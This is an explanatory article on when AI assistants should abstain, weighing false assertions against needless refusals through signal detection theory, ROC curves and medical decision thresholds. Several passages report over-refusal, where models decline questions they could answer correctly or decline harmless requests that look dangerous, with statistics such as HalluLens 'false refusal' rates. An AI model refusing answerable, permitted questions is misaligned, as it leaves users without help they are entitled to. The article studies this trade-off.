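# False assertions and needless refusals: setting the point at which an AI assistant declines to answer

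## Two kinds of error, and why reducing one can raise the other

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People use them to look up facts. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones are just as fluent. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives an example in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Its staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, and the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

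The usual word for this is "hallucination", but researchers disagree about what it covers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, uses it only for output that conflicts with the training data or with the user's own text. On that definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics host, although the statement was false by late 2024. The plainer term "false assertion" means an untrue statement given as fact, whatever its origin.

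An assistant can make fewer false assertions by saying "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge, which is called abstention. But it has at best an imperfect indication of whether a given answer is right, so if it abstains whenever that indication is weak, it will withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones.

### The four outcomes

Suppose the assistant drafts an answer to every question. Each draft is either right or wrong, and the assistant either gives it to the user or withholds it.

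| | Draft is right | Draft is wrong, or no answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant answers** | Correct answer | False assertion |
| **Assistant abstains** | Needless refusal | Warranted abstention |

The two errors are the false assertion and the needless refusal. A false assertion can be checked against the facts, but a user can't identify a needless refusal, because "I don't know" looks the same whether the withheld draft was right or wrong. To detect needless refusals, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, first let the model decline questions, then ask it the declined questions again with an instruction to answer them all. Each correct answer on the second pass reveals a needless refusal.

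They also used four system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation) to make five models more or less likely to abstain on the same questions. Under the most cautious prompt, all five models got a higher share of the questions they attempted right, but a lower share of all questions, because they attempted fewer. An assistant that abstained on everything would make no false assertions, but it would be of no use.

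In a long answer, an assistant can also avoid falsehoods by leaving out whatever it is unsure of, and some of what it leaves out will be true and useful. Such an omission is harder to notice than a needless refusal, since the user still gets an answer. One of the *HalluLens* tests tries to measure this loss. Bang and colleagues split each long answer into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia. They report both the share of claims that Wikipedia supports and a recall score, which compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. Without the recall score, a model could do well by writing very little. Claude 3 Haiku had 65% of its claims supported and a recall of 59%. Claude 3 Sonnet had 57% supported and a recall of 65%, so it gave more supported claims, but a larger share of its claims were unsupported.

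GPT-4o, however, beat both of them on both measures, with 71% and 85%. A model with more knowledge can make fewer errors of each kind. The trade-off between the errors applies when the model stays the same and only its threshold for answering changes, so comparisons between different models need some care.

### Abstention and safety refusal

Assistants also decline requests because an answer could do harm, even when they might be able to answer correctly. An assistant abstains when it replies that it doesn't know an obscure local councillor's birthday, but makes a safety refusal when it declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen because the answer could do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document of safety tests published with the GPT-5 models, describes the traditional training for safety refusals, in which the model either helps as fully as it can or declines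 outright, depending on whether the company's policy allows the request and not on whether the answer would be true.

Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing on policy grounds are easy to confuse, partly because an assistant can use the same words for both. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" for abstentions in an experiment on how people react to them. An assistant could use the same sentence to refuse a request about a pathogen. Researchers also use the term "over-refusal" in both contexts. Pan and colleagues use it for declining a question that the model would have answered correctly, while other researchers use it for declining a harmless request that looks dangerous. The two problems need largely different remedies. Better knowledge of birthdays will reduce a model's need to abstain on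 questions about them, but better knowledge of microbiology won't stop it from declining a request that its developer's policy forbids.

### Why language models state falsehoods at all

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by fitting it to a large corpus, so that the probabilities it assigns to possible texts approximate the distribution of real text. The corpus does not label statements as true or false. The model can still learn spelling or when to close a bracket, because these follow patterns that appear throughout the corpus. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has no basis for predicting it unless it has learned the date from the text.

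Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this into a lower bound on the rate of false statements. Roughly, the argument starts with the share of birthdays in the training text that occur exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result, that share is close to the chance that the next birthday from the same source will be one the training text doesn't contain. A model that fits the source well must therefore give about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. But it cannot tell which date is right for each of these people, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

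*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, extends the result to models that respond to questions. In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a base model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. This is generous to the model, and real text, with its mistakes, would probably make matters worse.
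- The facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them does not help with the others.
- The training examples are independent draws from one source, and plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths.
- The model is calibrated, which here means that the probability it gives to groups of statements matches how often such statements really occur.

Calibration does a good deal of the work. In the form that Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, set out, the bound is

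rate of false statements ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − small terms,

where the small terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it, which they trained on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of one-off facts went from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements climbed from about 0% to about 50%. The rise was less than one for one, and miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, grew along with the one-off facts. They then spoiled the calibration on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and the rate of false statements fell by up to 40%. So the bound can be loosened, though at the price of a model that no longer reflects the frequencies in its source.

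A simpler way to avoid false assertions is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model fits its training text poorly, so the bound does not cover it. But an assistant does not have to resemble its training text. In the second stage of training, a developer can teach it to abstain where a base model would have produced a date, and OpenAI therefore rejects the idea that false assertions are inevitable. Developers have only partly adopted this approach, in part because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for an abstention.

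### Two models on the same questions

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it published results for two of its small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The models had to answer without searching the web. OpenAI's article on hallucination also reports how often each model abstained.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
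| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The o4-mini model makes nearly three times as many false assertions, but anyone who looked only at the first column would pick it because it leads there by two percentage points.

Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini had 2 percentage points fewer correct answers and 49 points fewer false ones, so it avoided roughly 25 false answers for every correct answer lost. That ratio is imprecise because the published figures are whole percentages, and the two-point gap could be nearer one or three. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini was also right on 46% of the questions it attempted, against 24% for o4-mini, which attempted nearly everything.

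We can't tell from these totals how many of gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions were needless. Finding out would take a second pass like the one Pan and colleagues used, in which the same model must answer the questions it had declined. If it can answer more questions correctly than o4-mini can, it withheld more right answers than the two-point gap suggests.

Both models have been superseded, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5.4 by March 2026 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), but guessing remains common. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares how models respond to factual questions they fail to answer correctly, in English and in Arabic. The Jais models mostly abstained, while most of the openly available models and two of the three frontier models guessed on almost every such question.

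### When caution costs more

SimpleQA favors caution because its questions are hard for small models. o4-mini attempted nearly all of them and was wrong three times in four, so withholding its draft answer would usually have been right. *HalluLens* includes a test that favors answering. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages. They assumed that nearly every large model has trained on Wikipedia, so an ideal model could answer all of them. They gave the test to 13 models, most of them from 2024.

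Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had the lowest error rate of the 13 models when it answered, with 26.84% of its answers wrong. But it declined 56.77% of the questions, so it got only 31.62% of the whole set right. GPT-4o declined 4.13% and got 52.59% of the set right, but 45.15% of the answers it gave were wrong. As a share of all the questions, false answers came to about 12% for the Llama model and about 43% for GPT-4o. The Llama model thus had 21 points fewer correct answers and 32 points fewer false ones, or about one and a half false answers avoided for each correct answer lost. That ratio is only suggestive, because the two models differ in what they know, but it is far below the ratio of about 25 on SimpleQA.

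*HalluLens* counts every one of those abstentions as a "false refusal" because the answer was on Wikipedia. By definition, though, a refusal is needless only if the model would have answered correctly. A model can be trained on a page and retain nothing from it, and the Llama models declined most often on the obscurest pages, where their draft answers were presumably least accurate. The 56.77% is therefore an upper bound on the model's needless refusals, and the true figure is probably much lower.

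A high rate of abstention also does not guarantee that the remaining answers are accurate. Claude 3 Sonnet declined to answer 56.68% of the time, almost exactly as often as the large Llama model, and was wrong in 56.24% of the answers it did give.

Whether the Llama model or GPT-4o did better on this test depends on how much worse a false assertion is than no answer, which the test cannot determine. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows how much this weighting affects rankings by re-scoring older SimpleQA results for eight models. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest share of correct answers, followed by GPT-4o. If each false assertion cancels one correct answer, o1-preview stays first but GPT-4o drops to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. If each false assertion cancels two, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first with 5.7% of the questions right, and o1-preview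 falls to fifth. Under either rule, a program that abstained on every question would have scored higher than all eight models.

Asking users which error they prefer does not settle how often an assistant should abstain. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate correct answers, false answers and abstentions. The participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the abstentions. The false answers came in between, even though the participants rated them as less accurate than the correct ones. But the participants did not have to live with the results of acting on the answers, as a person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine does. Someone still has to decide how many lost answers one avoided falsehood is worth.

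## Signal detection theory: separating what a system can tell apart from where it draws the line

An assistant may abstain often because its confidence score doesn't distinguish well between right and wrong drafts, or because its threshold for answering is high. A better score would help in the first case and a lower threshold in the second, but the number of abstentions alone doesn't show which case applies. Signal detection theory measures the two causes separately. It also gives a formula for the best threshold, once someone has decided how many correct answers are worth losing to avoid one false one.

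Signal detection theory grew out of radar. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes how operators in the Second World War watched a screen for dots that lit up briefly. Many things could cause a dot, so an operator who reported every faint one would catch more aircraft but also raise more false alarms. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, and colleagues there applied it to human perception. Two of these colleagues, David Green and John Swets, set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Swets later helped bring it into medical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*.

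### Discrimination and threshold

The theory covers yes-or-no decisions, made on uncertain evidence, about whether a signal is present. A yes is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is absent. A no is a miss if the signal is present and a correct rejection if it is absent. The hit rate (H) is the share of cases with a signal that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of cases without a signal that get one.

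For an assistant, the signal is present when the draft answer is correct, and "yes" means giving the user that draft. A hit is then a correct answer, a miss is a needless refusal, a false alarm is a false assertion, and a correct rejection is a warranted abstention.

The theory assumes that the evidence on each occasion boils down to a single number, such as a confidence score. Correct drafts tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. In the standard version, the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the two curves have the same width. Two quantities then describe the observer completely:

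d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d', is the number of standard deviations between the averages of the two groups. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, and is positive for a cautious assistant and negative for one that answers readily. Some textbooks put the zero elsewhere. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* measures c from the average of the no-signal group, which makes every value larger by half of d'.

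*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates d' and c with made-up figures for mammography. With a strict threshold, a radiologist detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of the women without cancer. With a lenient one, the figures are 95% and 50%. It's hard to tell from these percentages whether the radiologist has become better or worse at reading mammograms. But d' barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64, while c falls from 0 to −0.82, so almost all of the change is in the threshold.

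A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool, although one rarely called it and the other called it on most examples.

If we move the threshold from very strict to very lenient and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step, we get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A higher d' pushes the whole curve towards the top left corner, where there are many hits and few false alarms. Changing c only moves the observer along the curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct draft scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Under the standard assumptions, a d' of 1.5 gives an area of 0.86, and a d' of 2.5 gives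 0.96.

Studies of refusal often code the decision the other way round. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treat an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the "yes". With this coding, a lower c means more refusals, and c averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. Abstention could be coded the same way, with a wrong draft as the signal and an abstention as the "yes". In that case d' would stay the same and c would change sign, so anyone comparing values of c between papers has to check the coding first.

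### The best threshold

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention is worth 0, and a false assertion costs L, the penalty ratio. At a given confidence score x, answering has an expected value of

P(correct | x) − L × P(wrong | x).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when the odds that the draft is correct are greater than L to 1. If L is 9, the draft must be more than 90% likely to be correct.

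Those odds depend on two things. By Bayes' rule, they equal the odds before anyone looks at the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how much more often correct drafts get that score than wrong drafts do. If p is the base rate of correct drafts, the assistant should answer when

likelihood ratio at x > L × (1 − p)/p.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the general rule in 1954. It lets each of the four outcomes have its own value, and replaces L with a ratio. The numerator is the value of a correct rejection minus that of a false alarm, and the denominator is the value of a hit minus that of a miss. The required likelihood ratio equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best point.

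With equal-width normal curves, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is e raised to the power d'x. Taking logarithms gives the threshold directly:

best c = ln[L × (1 − p)/p] / d'.

A higher penalty ratio raises the threshold, and so does a lower base rate.

People don't follow this formula exactly. Landy reports that when one error is worse than the other, or one case is more common, people usually shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Language models can shift in the right direction too. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, with prompts that described one answer as risky. GPT-5's c was always below −0.6 when one answer carried the risk and above 0.6 when the other did. The experiment did not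 compare these shifts with the optimal ones, so GPT-5 may also have moved too little, or too much. In some conditions the prompts also changed d', once by 41%.

### A thousand questions

In this example, 700 of the assistant's 1,000 draft answers are correct, and the confidence score has a d' of 1.5. If a false assertion does as much harm as a correct answer does good, L is 1.

1. The required likelihood ratio is 1 × 300/700, or 0.43.
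2. Its logarithm is −0.85. Dividing by 1.5 gives a threshold of −0.56.
3. The average correct draft lies 0.75 above the midpoint, and so 1.31 above the threshold. On a normal curve, 90.6% of cases lie above a point that far below the average. The assistant gives 634 of the 700 correct drafts.
4. The average wrong draft lies 0.75 below the midpoint, and so 0.19 below the threshold. That leaves 42.7% of wrong drafts above it, and the assistant gives 128 of the 300.

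The same steps with a penalty ratio of 9, and then with a better score, give the other columns.

| | d' = 1.5, L = 1 | d' = 1.5, L = 9 | d' = 2.5, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required likelihood ratio | 0.43 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Threshold c | −0.56 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Hit rate | 90.6% | 44.0% | 76.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 42.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Correct answers | 634 | 308 | 533 |
| Needless refusals | 66 | 392 | 167 |
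| False assertions | 128 | 15 | 11 |
| Warranted abstentions | 172 | 285 | 289 |

When d' stays at 1.5, raising the threshold removes 113 false assertions and 326 correct answers, or almost three correct answers for each false assertion. Each further increase loses more correct answers per false assertion avoided. Once the threshold reaches 0.90, raising it further would lose nine correct answers for each false assertion avoided, which a penalty ratio of 9 counts as an equal trade.

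The trade is worth making at that penalty. If each false assertion cancels nine correct answers, the cautious threshold scores a little over 170 points, while the lenient one, with its 634 correct answers, scores about −518.

Raising d' from 1.5 to 2.5 at the same penalty ratio gives 225 more correct answers and 4 fewer false ones. A better score always makes it possible to reduce both false assertions and needless refusals, but the best threshold may not reduce both. With a d' of 0.5 and a penalty ratio of 9, the assistant should answer only five or six of the 1,000 questions, because it can hardly ever be 90% sure, and it would make fewer than one false assertion. Raising d' to 1.5 would increase false assertions to 15 and add about 300 correct answers.

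Radiologists have faced the same choice about how to use an improvement. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms, first in their usual way and months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. With a gain of that size, radiologists reading mammograms from 1,000 patients, 320 of whom have cancer, could find 42 more cancers with no more false alarms, or avoid 82 false alarms without missing more cancers. Swets and colleagues note that other thresholds would divide the gain differently.

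### Lessons from diagnostic tests

Medicine has its own names for these quantities. The sensitivity of a test is its hit rate, the share of people with the disease who test positive. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. A patient who tests positive wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease. For an assistant, the positive predictive value is the share of its answers that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of its abstentions that were warranted.

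MedCalc's *ROC curves*, a page from a statistics manual, warns that predictive values depend heavily on the base rate. With a d' of 1.5 and a penalty ratio of 1, the assistant gave 634 correct answers and 128 false ones, so its positive predictive value was 83%. If its users turn to harder questions, on which only 300 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, it will give 272 correct answers and 299 false ones. Its positive predictive value will drop to 48%, although it can tell right drafts from wrong ones as well as before.

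Likelihood ratios make this calculation quick. For a positive result as a whole, the ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 2.12, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. Multiplying it by starting odds of 700 to 300 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. Starting odds of 300 to 700 give 0.91 to 1, or 48%.

For the harder questions, the best c also rises from −0.56 to +0.56 at the same penalty ratio, and the assistant then gives 172 correct answers and 66 false ones. A threshold tuned on easy questions is therefore too lenient for hard ones.

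Hit and false-alarm rates often change as questions get harder, although the calculation above assumed they stay the same. Clinicians call it a spectrum effect when a test's sensitivity or specificity changes with the mix of patients, for instance because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease. Swets and colleagues report on a set of 146 breast-cancer cases. On the 56 most difficult cases, the radiologists' area under the curve was only 0.60, not far above chance, and a checklist with a computed probability raised it to 0.72. On the full set, the same aid added just 0.02. They also warn that a sample made up only of cases confirmed by pathology will tend to contain the easier ones.

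The questions used to test an assistant can mislead in the same way. If half are common knowledge and the rest are extremely obscure, almost any confidence score will separate right drafts from wrong ones. The same score may do much worse on moderately difficult questions, where wrong drafts look plausible.

Many medical studies choose a cut-off by maximizing Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The formula has no explicit weights, but it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, as W. J. Youden wrote in 1950. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes it the same way and adds that equal weights rarely suit real clinical needs.

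But the index gives equal weight to the two error rates, and Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this gives equal weight to each error only when half the population has the disease. If a quarter has it, one missed case counts as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters have it, the ratio is reversed. Smits works through a made-up test on 120 people with three possible cut-offs. When both errors are equally harmful, the best cut-off differs between the two populations, but Youden's index is highest at the same cut-off in both.

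In the 1,000-question example, Youden's index is highest at c = 0, where the assistant gives 541 correct answers and 68 false ones. That threshold is best only if the penalty for a false assertion is 2.33 times the gain from a correct answer. On the harder questions, with 300 correct drafts, the index is highest at the same threshold, but the penalty ratio that makes it best is 0.43. Someone who used the index on both sets would therefore be treating a false assertion as less than half as bad as a lost correct answer on the harder questions, where false assertions are more common.

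Smits objects only to using the index by default. It can suit screening for a rare disease, where a false alarm leads to just a visit to the doctor. As *From blue November to broader diagnosis* puts it, which error matters more is a clinical decision rather than a statistical one.

### Judging one's own answers

Psychologists call a judgment about the world, such as whether an aircraft is present, a type 1 judgment, and a judgment about whether one's own response was right a type 2 judgment. An assistant makes a type 2 judgment when it decides whether to give a draft answer, so the hit and false-alarm rates in the 1,000-question example are type 2 rates. These are harder to interpret than type 1 rates because a model's ability to spot its own mistakes depends partly on how good it is at the task. Two models may differ in type 2 discrimination because one monitors itself better, or only because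 it has better evidence to work with.

For two-choice tasks, psychologists deal with this by calculating meta-d', the type 1 d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio, the fraction of the available evidence that reaches the confidence rating. Servajean and Servajean measured it in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models used most but not all of the evidence. Mistral had a higher M-ratio when telling speech from writing than DeepSeek had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative, but DeepSeek had the higher type 2 area under the curve because it was better at its task.

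Meta-d' is of little help with ordinary questions such as "Who designed this bridge?", because they do not offer two choices and so provide no type 1 d' to divide by. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) therefore restricts meta-d' to two-choice tasks. For other questions, it calculates a type 2 d' from how often a model says it knows the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Jon-Paul Cacioli applied the M-ratio to open questions but later withdrew the results. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that the method uses the same table of correctness and confidence for both halves of the ratio, which forces it close to 1 whatever the model does.

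Setting a threshold doesn't require the M-ratio, because the type 2 ROC curve shows which combinations of correct answers and false assertions are available, whatever the source of the discrimination. That source matters more to a developer deciding whether to improve the model's knowledge or its confidence score.

### Temperature, and curves of different widths

When an experimenter changes the payoffs, human observers move their threshold, but their d' stays about the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether language models respond the same way to changes in temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The confidence score for each answer was the average log-probability that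 the model gave to its tokens (words or pieces of words).

Raising the temperature increased c, but it also increased the area under the curve, by between 0.07 and 0.15, so temperature is not a pure threshold control. Accuracy fell, with the Llama 3 base model getting 59.2% of one question set right at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. In a human experiment, the stimulus stays the same when the payoffs change, whereas changing the temperature can change the model's answer. The larger area therefore doesn't show that the model knows more. Higher temperatures probably add careless answers that are wrong and improbable, and these are easy to detect, which would make the improvement a kind of spectrum effect.

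The results also cast doubt on the assumption of equal widths. When both axes of an ROC curve are in z units, the standard model predicts a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means scores vary more among correct drafts than among wrong ones. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature.

A human check, however, showed that the scoring program missed 30% of the correct answers, mostly because they were wordy or used a name that wasn't on the list. By July it was clear that this had lowered some models' results more than others, contrary to what Cacioli had argued in March. The program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* re-scores the trials and adds Google's Gemma 2 as a fourth model. It reports slopes from 0.78 to 1.18, so the widths differ, but in no consistent direction.

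The effect of temperature shrank as well. Between 0.3 and 1.0, how informative confidence was about correctness hardly changed in three of the four models (all but the Llama 3 base model). The narrower range and a different measure may explain part of the shrinkage. Accuracy still fell as temperature rose, and that alone makes temperature a poor way to set a threshold, because changing it also changes the drafts and so the base rate. Even the July figures are provisional, since a further check found that 18% of the answers the corrected program still rejected were right.

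A single threshold is reasonable, even though in theory the ideal rule can use two when the widths are unequal. If scores vary more among correct drafts than among wrong ones, the very lowest scores, as well as the highest, are more likely to come from correct drafts. Landy shows that the ideal observer would then say yes at both extremes. An assistant that did this would give the answers it was least sure of. But in every combination of model and question set that Cacioli checked, accuracy rose steadily from the least confident quarter of answers to the most confident. For Gemma 2 on one set, it went from 31% to 54%, 69% and 86%. The two-threshold rule depends on the far tails of the normal curves, where the curves may not fit the data. Unequal widths do make the simple d' formula give a different value at each threshold, so the area under the curve is a safer summary.

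Cacioli's re-scored data also show how much discrimination matters when a model is allowed to abstain. Suppose each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about.

| Model | Right when answering everything | Right when answering the most confident half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 0.76 |

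Gemma 2 knows the most but has the least informative confidence, and Llama 3 Instruct overtakes it. A comparison of four small models can't establish a general rule, but the theory predicts this pattern. A model's confidence can also be much more informative in one subject than in another. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology, so a single threshold for every subject would let through more errors there than the average suggests.

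### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer, such as one about the second wife of a man who married only once. Draft answers to these questions may score differently from ordinary wrong answers, and the two-curve model has no separate curve for them.

Suppose users add 200 such questions to the 1,000, and the assistant keeps the cautious threshold of 0.90 with a d' of 1.5. If the new drafts score like its other wrong drafts, it will add about 10 false assertions to the original 15. If the questions sound so natural that the drafts score like correct ones, it will add about 88. In testing, if the unanswerable questions are obvious nonsense with very low scores, including them will raise the measured area under the curve, even though the assistant has become no better at judging its answers to real questions. It is therefore better to calculate the false-alarm rate on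 unanswerable questions separately.

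## How medicine derives a threshold from benefit and harm

The formula for the best threshold requires a penalty ratio, which signal detection theory doesn't provide. In medicine, clinical trials can often provide one because they record how many people a treatment saves and how many it injures. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to use such figures to calculate the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat.

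### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who has run out of tests and must either treat a patient or not. The patient is either sick or well, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number that expresses how good or bad it is. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, the expected utilities are

treating: p × U(sick, treated) + (1 − p) × U(well, treated)

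not treating: p × U(sick, untreated) + (1 − p) × U(well, untreated).

Let B be the benefit of treating the sick, which is U(sick, treated) minus U(sick, untreated). Let H be the harm of treating the well, which is U(well, untreated) minus U(well, treated). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pB − (1 − p)H, and treating is better when this is above zero. That happens when

p > H / (H + B).

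An assistant with a draft answer faces the same choice. Giving the draft corresponds to treating, a correct draft to a sick patient, and the penalty ratio L to H/B. The threshold is then L/(1 + L), which is 90% when L is 9, as before.

Thresholds in medicine are often much lower, because many treatments help people who have the disease far more than they harm people who don't. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through the case of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Anticoagulants, which hinder clotting, reduce this danger but can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema estimates that 10% of patients with a clot die soon after if untreated and 2% if treated. Among patients without a clot, treatment kills 1%. The benefit, B, is therefore 8 percentage points and the harm, H, is 1, which gives a threshold of 1/9, or 11.1%.

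At that threshold, most of the people who receive the drug don't need it. Of 900 patients with an 11.1% chance of a clot, 100 have one and 800 don't. Treating them all saves eight of the 100 and kills eight of the 800, so the doctor has no reason to prefer either course. At any higher probability, treatment saves more people than it kills. The estimates are rough, but the threshold doesn't depend on them very much. If the ratio of benefit to harm is between 5 and 15, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%.

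A toxic treatment can push the threshold above one half. Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients without a drug and 16% with it, and the drug kills 6% of the people who take it without having the disease. B is 4 and H is 6, so the doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above 60%. B is small partly because it already subtracts the sick patients killed by the drug's side effects.

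In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note that this result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. They add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find utilities hard to measure, and that doctors are reluctant to count money as a harm.

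### Two thresholds when there is a test

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a third option for the doctor, running a test and treating only if the result is positive. The test can be wrong, and it may itself be expensive or risky. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) compares the expected loss under each option. TPR and FPR are the test's true-positive and false-positive rates, and T is the loss from running the test, in the same units as B and H.

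- Not treating loses B whenever the patient is sick: pB.
- Treating loses H whenever the patient is well: (1 − p)H.
- Testing loses B when the test misses the disease, H when it gives a false alarm, and T every time: p(1 − TPR)B + (1 − p)FPR × H + T.

Setting the first and third losses equal gives the lower threshold, and setting the second and third equal gives the upper one:

lower threshold = (FPR × H + T) / (TPR × B + FPR × H)

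upper threshold = ((1 − FPR) × H − T) / ((1 − TPR) × B + (1 − FPR) × H).

The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the upper one.

Habbema applies this to venography, an X-ray of the veins that shows almost for certain whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, the lower threshold is 0.2/8, or 2.5%, and the upper one is (1 − 0.2)/1, or 80%. A patient with a 90% chance of a clot should therefore go straight to treatment, because the small chance of avoiding a needless drug doesn't justify the risk of the X-ray.

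Even a free and harmless test can be pointless if it makes mistakes. A hypothetical scan with no risk that detects 90% of clots and gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without one has an upper threshold of 54%. If the probability of a clot is 54% before the scan, a negative result lowers it to 11.1%, the treatment threshold. Above 54%, the doctor should treat even after a negative result, so the scan can't change the decision.

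As the harm from the test itself (T) rises, the two thresholds move towards each other. They meet at the treatment threshold when T equals (TPR − FPR) × BH/(B + H), and above that value nobody should have the test. For venography the limit is a death rate of 0.89%. The term TPR − FPR is Youden's index, which determines how much a yes-or-no test can be worth, even though it is a poor way to choose a cut-off.

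### Malaria in Burkina Faso

In many rural clinics in Burkina Faso, nurses decide whether a feverish patient should get malaria drugs. In 2010, the World Health Organization advised giving everyone with a fever a rapid blood test and treating those who tested positive. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) checked that advice against Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds, using data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients.

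The first calculation counts only deaths. Untreated malaria kills an estimated 3.7% of patients under five in the area but 0.14% of older patients, who have usually had it before. The assumed risk from the drugs, an artemisinin combination, is one death per 10,000 treatments, or 0.01%. Because this risk is the same for patients with and without malaria, H + B equals the death rate from untreated malaria. The treatment threshold is 0.01/3.7, or 0.3%, for young children and 0.01/0.14, or 7.1%, for everyone else.

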